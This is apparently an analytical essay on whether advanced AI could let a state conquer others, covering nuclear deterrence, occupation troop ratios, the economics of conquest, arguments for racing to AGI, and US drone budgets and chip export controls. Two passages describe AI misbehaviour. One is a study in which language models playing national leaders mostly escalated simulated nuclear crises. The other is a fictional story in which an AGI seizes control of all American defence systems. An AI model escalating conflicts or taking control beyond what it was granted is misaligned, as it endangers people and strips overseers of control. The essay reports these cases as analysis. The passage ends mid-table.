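Pimpale thinks the defender's advantage rests mainly on cost, and that AI could reverse it by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country building interceptors goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the country building missiles would go bankrupt first instead. That would be a hundredfold cut, but he predicts that AI could reduce military costs only about tenfold. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the country using interceptors would still have to fire several at each warhead and waste others on decoys.

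Even the tenfold cut needs more than cheap research. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, their costs would fall by between a half and two-thirds. To get down to a tenth, they would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale's partial reply is that bought-in parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its materials may cost a few thousand. He also says that his forecast doesn't require better robots, but it would be much easier to believe with them.

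Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare for a disarming strike. His scenario assumes AI that can do most office work and programming but isn't necessarily superintelligent. If the recent forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, his starting date may be too late. The country would still have to manufacture the satellites and interceptors, and an industrial build-up on that scale would warn the other side and give it a reason to act.

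The most dangerous breakthrough might therefore be a hidden one, such as a better way for the leader in AI to analyse the satellite pictures and sonar recordings it already had. As Winter-Levy points out, rivals might not learn that their submarines had become detectable, so they would have no reason to change how they hid them. He and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open such "windows of vulnerability", but they expect slow bureaucracies and frightened leaders to make them hard to use.

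*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two, arguing that a deterrent gives a state time to build a better one and so helps most if the state has good AI of its own. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which could use its own AI to invent new ways of retaliating. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so the essay predicts that its power will fade as other economies outgrow it. Smaller nuclear states would be easier to overcome. The conclusion about China seems sound as long as the gap in AI stays near seven months. The essay may be too pessimistic about the others, because a country can hang netting over its roads and build decoys without advanced AI.

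### Getting around the deterrent

Some of Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence would apply even if the defender's arsenal survived. He suggests that a country might take over others through AI surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. An attacker might also bet that the defender would not use its weapons. Amodei is unsure whether a democracy would use them against a drone swarm, even one that had a substantial chance of conquering it. He wants democracies to protect their arsenals better, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume that this will work. High stakes are a good reason to prepare for deterrence to fail, but they are little indication of how likely that is.

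Goldstein and Salib accept that deterrence has limits. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. For the same reason, they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think that if China won the race to AGI, the United States would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most other countries must rely on a nuclear ally for this protection or do without it.

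The leading side could also use overwhelming conventional forces to win concessions one at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. But nobody knows in advance which demand would start one. If each of ten demands has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that AI might reduce this risk by predicting or manipulating the other side's leaders, but also that those leaders will have AI advisers that help them resist.

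Deterrence also fails if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as advanced cyberattacks or diseases whose symptoms take a long time to appear. A state could use these to weaken a rival anonymously, but it would reveal itself if it then occupied the rival's capital.

### Warheads, warnings and automatic retaliation

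A state may react to a threat to its arsenal long before the threat is real. In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040. They thought rivals' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities. They wrote before modern language models, and Geist has since put more weight on AI's ability to deceive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his view that this ability could help deterrence survive. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise conclude that new technologies could help states hide their own forces and communicate with them, as well as find the enemy's.

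The simplest response is to build more weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicted arms races because a larger arsenal can make up for an enemy's better tracking. This is expensive, and Pimpale thinks a state behind in AI might pay more for each new silo than its rival paid to defeat it. He lists arms-control treaties as an alternative but doubts that the leading state would sign one that helped only the other side. A desperate state might also try to sabotage the leading state's AI projects.

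A state can also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This makes missiles in silos much safer because the warheads would hit empty silos. But it leaves leaders very little time to decide. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states that fear for their arsenals will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

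False alarms have already happened. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack. A policy with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a launch by mistake has a 26 percent chance of causing at least one over 30 years.

Automatic retaliation would go further and remove people like Petrov from the decision. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Russia reportedly still maintains it. In 2022 North Korea declared that an attack endangering its command system would bring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", and some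 American analysts want an AI version for the United States, according to the Modern War Institute. Such a system strengthens deterrence because an attacker can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the enemy's leaders, but it also allows a faulty sensor to start a nuclear war.

AI might not give cautious advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of rival states. The other side backed down after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and more often it escalated. The experiment reveals little about how human leaders would act, because no real cities were at risk, and newer models may behave differently. But it is a reason not to let software decide whether to fire nuclear weapons in the few minutes that launch on warning allows.

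Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take such risks if they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. A government that trusts its submarines can wait, check a warning and keep people in charge. He notes that militaries want control over their most destructive weapons, and that an AI warning system would have to be trained on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. The greatest danger comes early, when people trust a new system more than they should. Later, AI might make nuclear war less likely by recognising false alarms faster and giving leaders more time to think.

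Horowitz admits there is almost no evidence yet, but the pattern so far fits his argument. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted by automation. Autocrats have a further motive to automate, because a machine will not refuse an order to launch.

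Horowitz's argument also works in reverse. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. China has little reason to break that promise while it believes enough of its missiles would survive an attack. It would have a much stronger reason if American AI began to find Chinese submarines.

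## Conquering and holding territory with machines

If a state got around its enemies' nuclear weapons, or attacked a country that had none, its army of machines might destroy the defending forces within days. The winner would then have to disarm the survivors, keep the water and electricity running, find people to administer the towns, and stop the inhabitants from organising a revolt. Premise 6 of the argument for AI conquest requires the winner to succeed at all of this, which military superiority does not guarantee. For example, five months of American control of the air in 2026 did not make Iran's government obey.

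### How many soldiers an occupation takes

In the best-known rule of thumb, from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, the RAND analyst Quinlivan (1995) argued that the force needed to keep order depends on the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas, because most of the soldiers and police have to protect and control the population. The United States, which was generally peaceful, had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. Britain used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952, and about as many in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years.

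At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, occupying a country of 1.4 billion people, about the population of China or India, would take 28 million. That is more than all the active soldiers in the world. A human army would need reserves as well, because troops have to rest and retrain. If they serve for six months and then spend two years at home, only a fifth are abroad at any time, so keeping 28 million in place would take 140 million.

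*Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) tested the rule on 41 campaigns against insurgents. It estimated that 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants gave an even chance of success and 40 gave a 75 percent chance. The table applies these ratios and some of Quinlivan's to a large country and to a world of 8 billion people.

| Standard | Per 1,000 people | Country of 1.4 billion | The world |
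|---|---|---|---|
| American police force in occupied Germany after 1945 | 2.2 | 3 million | 18 million |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 8 million | 46 million |
| Even chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 16 | 22 million | 128 million |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 28 million | 160 million |
| 75 percent chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 40 | 56 million | 320 million |

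These numbers are rough. Quinlivan calls his cases suggestive, not definitive. Kneece and colleagues counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents did not defeat the army, which is a weak standard for judging conquest. France's army was not beaten in Algeria, but Algeria still became independent in 1962. Kneece and colleagues also counted only the people living where the fighting took place, so an occupier that faced revolt in a tenth of a country would need far fewer troops than the table shows. Three of the campaigns failed even with more than 50 troops per 1,000 people.

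The Dupuy Institute, an American research group, compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents instead. In its 83 cases, governments nearly always won if they had more than ten times as many fighters as the insurgents. By this measure, the occupier of a country of 1.4 billion would need 14 million troops if one person in 1,000 took up arms, or 1.4 million if one in 10,000 did. But nobody knows the number of insurgents in advance, and a brutal occupation can increase it.

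### What robots and surveillance would change

Robots need no leave and can work long shifts. If a soldier is on duty for eight hours a day and a robot for 20, one robot replaces two and a half soldiers, and about 11 million robots could replace the 28 million soldiers. The world now installs just over 600,000 industrial robots a year, and these are much simpler than a robot that could patrol a city. At that rate, 11 million would take nearly 19 years to build. If output doubled every year, they would take a little over four years, and the 64 million needed for the whole world would take less than seven. After an industrial explosion, the number of robots required would probably not be enough on its own to prevent an occupation.

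AI surveillance of streets and messages could further reduce the number of patrols needed, but it could also lead to many false accusations. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to the resistance in a country of 1.4 billion, and the software judges 99 percent of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the 1.4 million resisters, but it would also accuse 14 million innocent people. If the occupier arrested everyone accused, ten out of every 11 prisoners would be innocent, and their families would have a new reason to resist. More accurate software would help a great deal, though people who knew about the surveillance would try to mislead it.

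Machines would also change the politics of occupation in the occupier's own country. Voters tend to turn against an occupation when soldiers die and it seems to make no progress. They would not mourn robots, so a government could keep an occupation going for much longer. The resistance might respond by attacking local people who worked for the occupier, the occupier's human officials, or cities in the occupier's country.

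An occupier also needs local knowledge, and much of it has traditionally come from local recruits. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel were police, most of them recruited locally. AI could replace some of what those police knew, because it could translate every language and recognize every face, but phone surveillance would reveal less once people stopped discussing sensitive things near their phones.

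The population's consent is harder to replace, and it saves more troops than robots would. The Americans policed their zone of Germany with about one-ninth of the force per inhabitant that Britain needed in Malaya, because most Germans obeyed. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, the United Nations had the same ratio as the Americans had in Germany, but it had no presence outside the large towns. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign armies have needed fewer troops when they tried to win people over than when they relied on coercion. Robots could help win people over by repairing houses and power lines, but they are more obviously useful for coercion.

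### Why occupations usually fail

Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, judged 24 military occupations since 1815 by whether they secured the occupier's long-term interests at a reasonable cost. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and 13 failures. Six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Occupations usually need a long time to succeed, he argues, but the longer they last, the more the inhabitants resent them and the more the occupier wants to leave. Machines might make the occupier more willing to stay, but they would not reduce the resentment. The United States occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and still failed.

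Edelstein identifies three conditions that make success more likely: the inhabitants believe they need help, usually because war has wrecked their country; they and the occupier fear the same enemy; and the occupier convinces them it will leave. Japan met all three after 1945, with the Soviet Union as the shared enemy. The Americans arrived with 450,000 troops, only about six per 1,000 inhabitants, and stayed for nearly seven years. They kept the emperor as a symbol, which reduced opposition.

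A state that wanted to rule the world permanently could meet only the first condition. After conquering its last rival, it would have no outside enemy to protect people from, and it could not credibly promise to withdraw. It might still win many people over if its AI made them much richer and healthier. Edelstein's failure rate doesn't apply directly to such a state, because he studied only occupations meant to be temporary. He left out colonies, annexations and the Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which lasted more than 40 years.

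Winning people over would probably remain slow even if everything else sped up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares technological progress at ten times the usual speed to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At that speed, an occupation as long as the postwar occupation of Japan would see nearly 70 years' worth of ordinary technological progress. The conqueror would have to keep its lead throughout and watch for anyone in the occupied countries developing a way to resist.

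### Whether conquest would pay

A ruthless occupier may not need consent. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He concluded that conquerors can profit from industrial societies if they are willing to crush opposition. City dwellers cannot grow their own food, so the occupier can make them work or starve. Liberman also thought that cameras, microphones and computer databases would help an occupier more than the resistance. By what he considered a conservative estimate, a conquered country is worth half as much as a committed ally. But he left out the cost of the war and the reactions of other states, and accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once these are included.

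Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objected that Liberman's cases were unusually favourable to the conqueror. A country that gives up easily in war, as France did in 1940, may also be easy to exploit afterwards. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but Germany never conquered it. Brooks also thought the Soviet empire lost money. By one estimate, it cost up to 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, and nearly two-thirds of that went to Eastern Europe.

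Brooks's main argument was that modern wealth depends on skilled people. Some of them can flee, and if a conqueror ships their machines home, there may be nobody there who can run them. Investors will also avoid the occupied country because they expect the conqueror to seize their profits, so new ideas will go unfunded. Brooks thought these problems together greatly reduced the value of conquering an advanced economy, though he did not think any one of them was decisive.

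Full automation would solve most of these problems for the conqueror. Its own AI could run the captured factories and laboratories, it could pay for research itself, and a strike by workers could not hurt it. But it would no longer need the inhabitants' work, which gave Liberman's conquerors a reason to keep people alive and fairly healthy. The inhabitants would be only an expense and a source of sabotage. A ruthless government might drive them out or let them starve, so conquest by machines could be much worse for its victims than most of the occupations Liberman studied.

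The conqueror would also have less to gain. If its economy doubled every year, capturing an undamaged economy half its size would add as much output as seven months of growth. If the war destroyed half of what it captured, the gain would equal about four months of growth. Land and minerals would still be worth taking because robots cannot make more of them. The conqueror might fence off the mines and ports and leave the cities alone, which would take far fewer robots than Quinlivan's rule suggests. Its strongest motive might be to stop anyone else from building an army of machines.

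Liberman's result could become stronger before it stopped applying, because while robots were still scarce, AI could direct forced workers and watch each of them continuously at a much lower cost than human overseers.

### Crossing the sea

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that large bodies of water are the main obstacle to world conquest. An invader can land only part of its army at a time, while the defenders are already ashore and can bring up reinforcements. According to the book-summary service getAbstract, Britain was not invaded in more than 400 years as a major power before 1945, while France has been invaded seven times since 1792.

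Transporting an army of robots would be fairly easy. If 50 robots fitted into a 40-foot container, about 20 of the largest container ships could carry 11 million of them. They would need electricity and spare parts but no food or drinking water. Landing them on a defended coast would be the hard part. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, used missiles and sea drones to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. AI could therefore make the sea an even better barrier for a country with plenty of drones. It would help a country much less if it had no drones or the attacker had already disabled them.

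Mearsheimer makes an exception for a state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation. He thinks such a state would be the only great power left. The United States came closest to this position just after the Second World War.

### The American nuclear monopoly

During its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had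 kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

The United States also lacked the soldiers for an occupation. It had cut its armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. By Quinlivan's rule, occupying the Soviet Union, which then had some 175 million people, would have taken 3.5 million soldiers.

American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, according to pimpale. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, said of nuclear war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." American leaders may also have thought they had more time than they did. Weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

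The American nuclear monopoly was not even very useful for making threats. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused a US proposal for an international authority to control nuclear technology everywhere. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June.

This history is good evidence that having a terrifying weapon first does not automatically lead to world domination. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a leader with robot factories might have enough weapons and soldiers. Leaders might still be unwilling to attack, but Eisenhower's objection was to the number of deaths. A president who believed that machines could disarm a rival in a day with few casualties would be much more tempted to attack.

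### How small forces built empires

Colonial history offers better precedents for conquest by a small, technologically advanced force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell within two and a half years. But in June 1520, before smallpox reached the city and before most of his local allies had joined him, the Aztecs drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. This makes it hard to tell how much steel and gunpowder contributed to his eventual victory.

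India is a clearer case because disease did not favour the invaders there. In early 1857 Britain controlled most of the subcontinent with about 40,000 British and more than 200,000 Indian soldiers, or about one soldier for every 1,000 people, one-twentieth of Quinlivan's ratio. It did this by hiring Indian troops, keeping many local princes in place and playing its opponents off against one another. When much of its Indian army in the north rebelled that year, Britain came close to losing the region.

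Two battles in Africa show how much an invader's success depended on whether the other side also had modern weapons. At Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its enemies and lost about 50 men. But at Adwa, two years earlier, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army. The Ethiopians greatly outnumbered the Italians and had bought large numbers of modern rifles, many of them from Europeans. Ethiopia stayed independent for another 40 years.

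Britain's reliance on local soldiers was a serious weakness that an army of machines could avoid. The conqueror would still benefit from local allies who could govern. A leader in AI might find them easily, since it could offer protection and technology to a discontented province or political party. The colonial cases therefore support the argument that machines could conquer territory more than the modern occupations do, provided the victims are far behind and divided. They support it much less if the target can get comparable AI, as Ethiopia got comparable rifles.

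### Domination without invasion

The leader could avoid the problems of occupation by leaving other governments in place and controlling what they do, perhaps by threatening them. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union influenced Finland's policies without having to govern the country with an army. Finland kept its democracy but avoided policies that would anger the Soviets, who had fought it twice and could have invaded again.

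Countries can use economic dependence to coerce even their allies. In 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain gave in within weeks. A country that ran its banks, hospitals and factories on foreign AI would be open to much stronger pressure, because the supplier could switch the AI off. The country could protect itself by keeping its own chips and a freely available model, which might be a few months out of date but would keep the hospitals open. A leader in AI that outgrew the rest of the world could apply this pressure to almost everyone.

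Covert influence is harder to resist because the victims may not know about it. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the shah then ruled as an American ally for 25 years. That operation took a handful of officers, some money and a network of Iranian agents. AI could run many such operations at once, with propaganda written for each voter and blackmail material on each official. But these operations can backfire. Resentment of the coup contributed to the 1979 revolution, and Iran has been hostile to the United States ever since.

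A leader that cared only about staying ahead could demand even less, and might get it without a war. For example, pimpale describes a treaty that puts advanced AI under one international project and severely punishes countries that break the rules. Inspectors would have to watch data centres, chip factories and weapons laboratories instead of billions of people. A nuclear power could still refuse to sign, as the Soviet Union refused the American plan of 1946.

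Calling all of this conquest would be misleading, since Finland made its own laws and Britain remained a great power after Suez. But a state that could make every other government obey on anything it cared about would meet Bostrom's standard of world domination without occupying any territory. A useful test is whether the weaker country could refuse the next demand and survive. Finland could refuse some Soviet demands, and after the Soviet Union collapsed it was free to join the European Union and later NATO. A country whose economy, communications and police all ran on the leading state's AI might be unable to refuse demands or break away later, even if it kept its flag and parliament.

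## The case for building military AI first

Few people who take AI conquest seriously conclude that nobody should build the weapons. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both conclude that democracies should build them before China does. Some of their arguments support buying more drones, while others support racing to superintelligence.

### Only comparable AI can counter AI

In January 2026 Amodei thought that a country would need comparably powerful AI to defend itself against AI weapons, even if it had its own drones, better cyber defence and some way of making people resistant to propaganda. Otherwise, the attacker would have more and better drones and would outsmart the defences. He also feared that a country that started late might never catch up, since each generation of AI helps to build the next.

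This argument supports keeping up rather than being first. If a model seven months out of date can still run a good defence, a country seven months behind is safe. It would need to lead only if AI improved itself so fast that a seven-month lead became decisive. Some good defences need hardly any AI. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable get around jamming, and a missile submarine deters an army of machines as well as a human one, as long as it stays hidden.

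### Why a democracy should lead

Aschenbrenner most fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but he thinks a robot army and police force could obey one person perfectly. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracy because he trusts systems that can find and correct their mistakes. Amodei also considers the Chinese government the greatest danger, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, because they could use it against their own citizens.

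Amodei proposes a global coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other, share intelligence, and make sure that together they had enough AI-powered drones and cyber defences. They would also coordinate their AI safety rules and refuse to use AI for repression. Amodei wants to make joining steadily more attractive than staying outside, until ideally the whole world joins. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs.

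China might not trust such a coalition, however democratic it was. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI, and in return the United States would stay out of its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But if the United States could disarm China with little harm to itself, only American restraint would hold the United States to its promise, and each new president could reconsider the deal.

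Precedents make Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere harder to believe. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, abandoned it in 2018 and went to war with Iran in 2026. Amodei's plan also weakens the promise, because he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. The Chinese Communist Party would probably take that as a plan to interfere.

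A government that represses its own people is not necessarily aggressive abroad, and democracies start wars too. So China has reason to resist American dominance even if American intentions are good, though a Chinese lead could still be dangerous, especially for Taiwan.

### A lead as time for safety work

Aschenbrenner expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even for the winner, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that AI much smarter than people will do what people want. He wants the leader to be able to delay for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power from improving the AI to making it safe. A country two years ahead would still lead by 18 months after such a delay, but a country only two months ahead would lose its lead, so he expects it to keep racing. With a lead of about seven months, the United States would be only a month ahead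 after a six-month delay.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that the United States was ahead in military AI, but that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to do what people intend. In any case, Hegseth treated the lead as something to extend rather than give up.

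Competition between American companies makes a delay harder still. A leading American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory, so a company that stopped for six months might stay ahead of China but fall behind other American companies. A law that applied to all of them would help, and Amodei has proposed one that would allow dangerous models to be blocked. The safety argument for leading would be much stronger if Congress had passed such a law.

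Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI, but he opens with a fictional story in which an early lead does not help. An American company reaches AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. In 2030 the American AGI takes control of all American defence systems after insisting that nothing else can stop China's. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI attacks, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The story illustrates a weakness in the argument, because the Americans have a head start and several years of extraordinary prosperity and still hand over their weapons to a system they cannot control.

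### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also realise that a few months' lead could be decisive, so each would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each, one gains very little by secretly building another 100. But building 100 gives a country an enormous advantage if both have promised to have none. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would be like the second case.

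Such an agreement would be difficult to check, because a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to design medicines. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on what the computers do, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite photographs, though the top of its range was almost four times the bottom. Inspectors inside the building could estimate it far more precisely.

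Aschenbrenner's own plan also needs inspectors, because after winning, the United States would have to make sure that nobody else was secretly building superintelligence. If inspectors could do that, they could use many of the same methods to check a mutual limit now. The main difference is enforcement, since a dominant United States could force a cheat to stop, while two equal powers might only be able to cancel the agreement and resume the race. His objection to treaties is strong if a few months of hidden work would be decisive, but much weaker if cheating would take a year of visible construction.

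### Helping weaker states defend themselves

The argument with the best evidence is that military AI can help a small country resist a large one. Amodei points out that drones have been vital to Ukraine's defence and would probably be vital to Taiwan's. Drones have helped Ukraine's short-handed army hold the front and have helped drive back the Russian fleet. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded. He hoped to delay the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived.

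Attackers can use the same weapons. Azerbaijan used drones to take territory from Armenian forces, and Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with them. China makes most of the world's commercial drones and is only about 130 kilometres from Taiwan at the nearest point. If China blockaded the island, Taiwan would have to fight mainly with the drones it already had, so help would have to arrive before a war.

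The argument also gives the United States little reason to be first in AI. Ukraine needed many adequate drones, and allies willing to supply parts and money, but it did not need better AI than Russia's.

### Drones now and superintelligence later

A country can buy drones without trying to build superintelligence. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres needs a camera, a cheap processor and software that people can already write. Decision-support systems such as Maven use models that companies already sell. A race to superintelligence mostly takes place in data centres, and could continue even if the armed forces stopped buying drones.

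In the United States, the Pentagon buys the weapons, while private investors pay for most of the research towards AGI. Segal notes that the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, and that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

The two are still connected, because a software update could put better AI in control of drones that a country already owns. A large fleet bought for defence could later become part of an army of machines, and a rival might act before it knew whether that would happen.

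### What the United States is building

In his strategy, Hegseth orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force, beginning with seven projects. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". That is plausible for software but not for a missile. Another project gives leading AI models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians.

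None of the seven projects is an attempt to build AGI, though the strategy also has a classified annex. Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he wants contracts to allow "any lawful use" of them. These aims can conflict, as the Pentagon found when it clashed with Anthropic over the company's restrictions and ordered contractors to remove Claude.

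The Pentagon also asked for a large increase in drone spending. According to Breaking Defense (2026), its Defense Autonomous Working Group, which took over a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of that request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on a separate $350 billion package that Congress had not passed by mid-November, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

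The Senate's bill is far more modest, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows.

| Item in the Senate bill for 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Additional munitions | $47.2 billion |
| Shipbuilding | $42 billion |
| F-35 fighters: buying, upgrading and maintaining them | $11.1 billion |
| Drones and defences against drones | $6.2 billion |
| Security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines | $1 billion |
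| Security assistance for Ukraine | $750 million |

The drone money includes an extra $3 billion for the working group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular budget, the group will have about 18 times its 2026 funding but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested. Drones and drone defences together would get less than 1 percent of the $1.1 trillion bill, so despite Hegseth's talk of a race, senators are not yet spending as if an army of machines would decide the next war.

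On September 30, 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that armed forces need a system built to adapt, not that any one type of drone wins wars, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command would both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers could improve them together. The armed forces would also create careers for specialists in autonomous weapons. This is a sensible response to the problem Horowitz identified, that armies often fail to exploit a new weapon because they won't reorganise around it.

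The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by January 7. It needs legislation to create a full new command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

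### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls do little to limit drones, which can fly on ordinary chips. They matter much more for the race to superintelligence, because a leading model needs tens of thousands of the best chips. Amodei considers the controls a major reason for the American lead and wants allies to adopt similar ones.

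Chinese companies could get around the rules by renting chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this loophole, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule restricts chip sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

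The rule may not last. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that it gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, and that it came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi. In December 2025, Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. He probably would not have offered those terms if he believed that chips would decide who rules the world.

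Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls help China build its own chip industry. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia do have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, though, so the controls can't explain all of its progress.

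Suppose China makes 4 units of computing power a year. Without controls, it would import another 20 a year, and its own output would grow by 25 percent a year. With controls, it would import nothing, but its output would grow by 60 percent a year.

| Year | China's annual supply with controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
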